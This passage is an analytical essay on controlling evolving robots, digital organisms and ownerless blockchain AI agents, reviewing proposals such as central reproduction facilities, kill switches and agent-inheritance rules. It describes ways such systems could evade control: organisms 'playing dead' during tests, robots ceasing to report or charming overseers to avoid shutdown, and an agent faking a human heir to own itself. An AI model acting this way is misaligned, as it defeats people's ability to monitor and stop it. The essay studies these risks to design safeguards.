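Responsibility for a destructive program is less clear when the program evolved than when a person wrote it. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, discuss this problem for machines that could reproduce physically. A computer would mutate a robot's digital genome or combine the genomes of two parents, and a workshop would build the offspring from 3D-printed parts and ready-made motors, sensors and batteries. They call this "second order engineering," because people design the evolutionary system and the system designs the robots.

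We usually hold people responsible only for things they had some control over. After many generations of mutation and selection, a robot may do something that its designers neither chose nor foresaw. Eiben and colleagues think it is unclear how responsible the designers would then be. This could create what philosophers call a responsibility gap, where there is a serious risk of harm but nobody is obviously responsible for it.

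Eiben and colleagues suggest closing the gap with a test that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed for autonomous machines. A system is under meaningful human control if its behavior follows human interests and if someone can trace that behavior to at least one person who understands both how the system works and its moral significance. Eiben and colleagues think close monitoring could largely meet the first condition, but they doubt that anyone yet understands evolution well enough to meet the second. Ray probably wouldn't have met it either, since he admitted choosing new kinds of mutation for Tierra by intuition.

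Failing the test shows that nobody had full control, but it does not clear the person who released the system of blame. He chose to start the process, where it would run, and whether anyone could stop it. He also knew beforehand that he could not predict the results, which is a reason to take more precautions and does not excuse harm.

*The Ethics of Life as It Could Be*, which is mainly about what we might owe to artificial life, compares its creators to pet owners and parents. The comparison also bears on what creators owe everyone else. People already expect a dog's owner to keep it from biting the neighbors, even though he didn't design the dog and can't predict everything it will do.

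Evolution may also be more predictable than the argument assumes. In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) propose testing this by running an evolving system for a fixed time, copying it into several separate runs with different random numbers, and measuring how much the runs diverge. Tierra already provides rough evidence of predictability, because its runs usually produced parasites. Anyone who released a similar system should have expected parasites, even though they could not have predicted which one would evolve.

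The releaser's share of the responsibility shrinks when other people alter what he released. A company that translated one of Ray's organisms into ordinary machine code would have removed the containment, and would have been more responsible than Ray for any damage its product caused. The coin holders who voted on the traits of Spore.fun's agents also had some part in the outcome.

### Creativity against control

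A researcher who accepts responsibility may still object that strict control would defeat the purpose of the experiment. Ecoffet and colleagues make this objection most carefully. They use the term "open-ended search" for any method meant to keep producing novelty, whether or not it uses evolution, and they distinguish between what the experimenter hopes for, what the system rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue.

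In ordinary machine learning, designers can reward almost exactly what they want, such as accuracy in a classifier. In open-ended search, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will lead to something interesting. Evolution on Earth rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence, among much else. Humans then developed aims of their own, and many use birth control. Ecoffet and his colleagues argue that nearly everything of moral worth, including art, love and justice, depends on this departure from what evolution rewarded. Designers who forced every agent to stick to the original reward might therefore prevent the interesting results they wanted.

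They illustrate the dilemma with two imaginary societies. In one, scientists study whatever they like and publish everything, so they discover a great deal, possibly including better weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may study and share, which is safer but might nearly halt progress. The three researchers do not say which society a designer should imitate, and they offer few confident recommendations.

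*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that open-ended AI trades control for creativity, and that constraints that work early on may fail as the system changes, so people must keep revising them. Experience with digital evolution supports the point about constraints, since organisms got around controls that Ofria and Sperl had set.

The supposed conflict is weaker for containment, which limits where organisms can act without deciding what they should become. Tierra's organisms were tightly contained, yet they evolved relationships that Ray had not planned. Containment does exclude any novelty that depends on contact with the outside world, but less contained systems have not been more creative so far. Neither Sperl's programs nor Spore.fun's agents showed anything as convincing as Tierra's first parasites, though these trials were short.

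Ecoffet and colleagues also looked for evidence in the history of domestication. Wolves became friendly dogs, and breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But attempts to intervene in wild ecosystems have often gone badly. An effort to increase honey production led to "killer bees," and cane toads released in Australia did great ecological damage without reducing the problem they were meant to solve. The researchers conclude that we should be humble about predicting such effects. Their examples also suggest that the outcome depends partly on whether people control breeding, as they did with the dogs and foxes but not with the toads.

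One of their proposed benchmarks would ask a search program to find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. This is hard even in a simulation, where a crash does no harm, and a release gives up that protection. In 2020 they thought it was still too expensive to run open-ended search in the real world, so they expected the main near-term danger to come from agents that evolved in simulation and then failed outside it. Spore.fun skipped the simulation, so some of the harm from any failure fell on strangers.

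### A point where reproduction can be stopped

To keep control over breeding, Eiben and colleagues proposed that robots could work anywhere but reproduce only at a central facility, which would build every new robot. Before building a robot, the staff could check its genome for safety and discard any genome that failed. They could also count births, limit the number per day and test each newborn before letting it out. If something went wrong, they could stop evolution by closing the facility.

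The proposal most directly addresses runaway multiplication, which Eiben and colleagues compare to a plague of locusts. They also worry that robots bred for a task might evolve harmful ways of doing it, such as cutting up car tires to get rubber. A third danger is that robots could become so capable that they start arranging people's lives for them. A facility that limits births can do less to prevent this danger, since a few very capable robots might be enough to cause it.

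An alternative is to build the safeguard into the robots by giving them no drive to reproduce anywhere else. Eiben and colleagues consider this useful but risky to rely on, because evolution can change a robot's drives, just as it removed the suicide code from Askenazi's replicators.

A central facility could also fail. Robots might find another way to reproduce, which Eiben and colleagues think is very unlikely and would address by controlling the supply of an essential component. They consider it more realistic that robots might stop reporting what they do, and would require a recorder like those in aircraft. Robots might also evolve large eyes or appealing sounds that made the people in charge too fond of them to close the facility. Testing newborns can also fail, as Ofria learned from the organisms that "played dead."

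Software poses a greater difficulty. A robot needs motors and batteries that somebody must supply, but a program needs only memory and processor time, so nothing forces its reproduction through one place. In Network Tierra, the program on each node carried out the births there. Ray's team planned a server for traffic between sites, which would have let them stop migration, but the organisms could have kept breeding within each site.

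The blockchain agents that Masumori's group built share a single contract for reproduction, much like Eiben's facility, but the group described no way to close the contract. A central point is useful only if somebody has the authority and ability to shut it. For agents that rent a language model from a company, the company could do this by cutting off access. This would not work for an agent like OpenLife's nyx, whose model ran locally.

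Eiben and colleagues raise a further objection to their own kill switch. If evolving robots count as a form of life, stopping them might be closer to killing than to turning off a machine. This objection is stronger against a switch that destroys individual robots than against closing the facility that makes new ones. Closing the facility would leave every existing robot running, and its genomes could be kept in case people later wanted to reopen it.

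### Agents without owners

All these proposals assume that someone is in charge, but *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) considers what happens when no one is. It calls an agent sovereign if no single party can end it, regardless of how capable it is. A very simple program could therefore be sovereign if it ran on a system built to resist interference, while an advanced agent on an ordinary cloud server is not, because the cloud company can stop it.

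Hu and Rong conclude that when a sovereign agent running in a trusted execution environment cheats someone out of money, everyone involved has a plausible reason to point to someone else. The company that owns the cables carries encrypted traffic that it cannot read. The computers that maintain the blockchain process every valid transaction, and an operator who refused one would break the rules and lose money. The owner of the server cannot see what the agent is doing, and the manufacturer designed the processor so that it could not look inside either. The developer may no longer have any control. People who hold the agent's coins help to finance it, but they cannot see inside it or stop it. The agent itself cannot be sued, because the law does not recognize it as a person.

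This account combines the problem of finding somebody to blame with that of finding somebody who can stop the agent, and the two need different solutions. It is often reasonable to blame the person who launched it, but Hu and Rong point out that the agent could keep running even after that person is punished.

Hu and Rong overstate how hard it is to stop an agent. A court can order a server's owner to switch off the machine. If the agent moved elsewhere, the authorities would have to persuade or compel many owners, which is difficult but not impossible. The main example is also doubtful. Hu and Rong write that even Spore.fun's developers could not terminate its agents, although the pair's own earlier study had reported a kill switch.

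Hu and Rong's remedies are mostly suggestions for research. Designers could look for systems that resist arbitrary interference but allow intervention under agreed conditions. The operators of a blockchain could act together where none can act alone. Agents could carry verified identities and reputations, under schemes such as "Know Your Agent." Governments could cooperate across borders and put pressure on an agent through its need for money and computing power. Hu and Rong also mention "moral entanglement," under which people take responsibility for an agent's later actions even if they no longer direct it.

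The most practical suggestion is to build limits into an agent before its launch, while an identifiable person still controls it. But anyone can launch an agent on these networks without permission, so a careless developer can leave the limits out.

An agent may also lose its owner by accident. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagine an agent that keeps trading after its owner has died or lost the password. It stops only when its money runs out, and anyone who sends it more can restart it, even decades later. They call such agents feral, after domesticated animals that have established themselves in the wild. Feral animals do harm because they are good at surviving, not because they are defective. Free-ranging cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds a year in the United States.

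Hu and Fangting present a fictional technical standard, dated February 20, 2035, that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a designated heir. When a registry records the owner's death, the heir can claim the agent. If no heir comes forward, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few vote, the agent passes to a collectively managed fund of ownerless agents.

Hu and Fangting then attack their own standard, using language models to help invent the attacks. In one attack, thieves bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, then take over her agents. Worse, a rule that transfers something valuable when a particular person dies gives the heir a reason to want that death. Hu and Fangting add more witnesses, delays and a period in which the supposedly dead owner can object. In the last attack, an agent buys false credentials for an invented human, hires people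 to pass the identity checks and presents that human as its heir, so that it gains ownership of itself when its real owner dies.

The exercise reveals real flaws in the design, but because it is fiction, it cannot show how likely any of this is. Hu and Fangting also rely on weak evidence from Spore.fun that agents develop in new directions when exposed to a market. In both Spore.fun and OpenLife, lack of money has so far limited agents more effectively than any standard. This could change as agents become more capable. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a 2026 commentary, predicts that agents with no human owner will pay for their own computing "sooner or later."

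Hu and Fangting draw some more practical ideas from wildlife law. Many countries forbid abandoning animals, and a similar rule could require developers to arrange for someone to take over their agents. Whoever captured an ownerless agent might become its owner and be responsible for it from then on. If nobody could destroy a harmful agent, companies could isolate it by freezing its funds or refusing it service. In 2016, blockchain users took even stronger action when they changed the rules of the entire Ethereum network to stop a single runaway contract, known as The DAO, but the decision was bitterly disputed.

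Hu and Fangting concede that their standard would bind only developers who chose to follow it. Under a simpler rule, hosting companies could stop every agent at regular intervals unless a living person renewed its contract. This would avoid the need to prove that anyone had died, and it would work even if the agent's code changed, because the hosting companies would enforce it. They would still have to check that the person was real, and an agent with enough money could look for a company that did not check.
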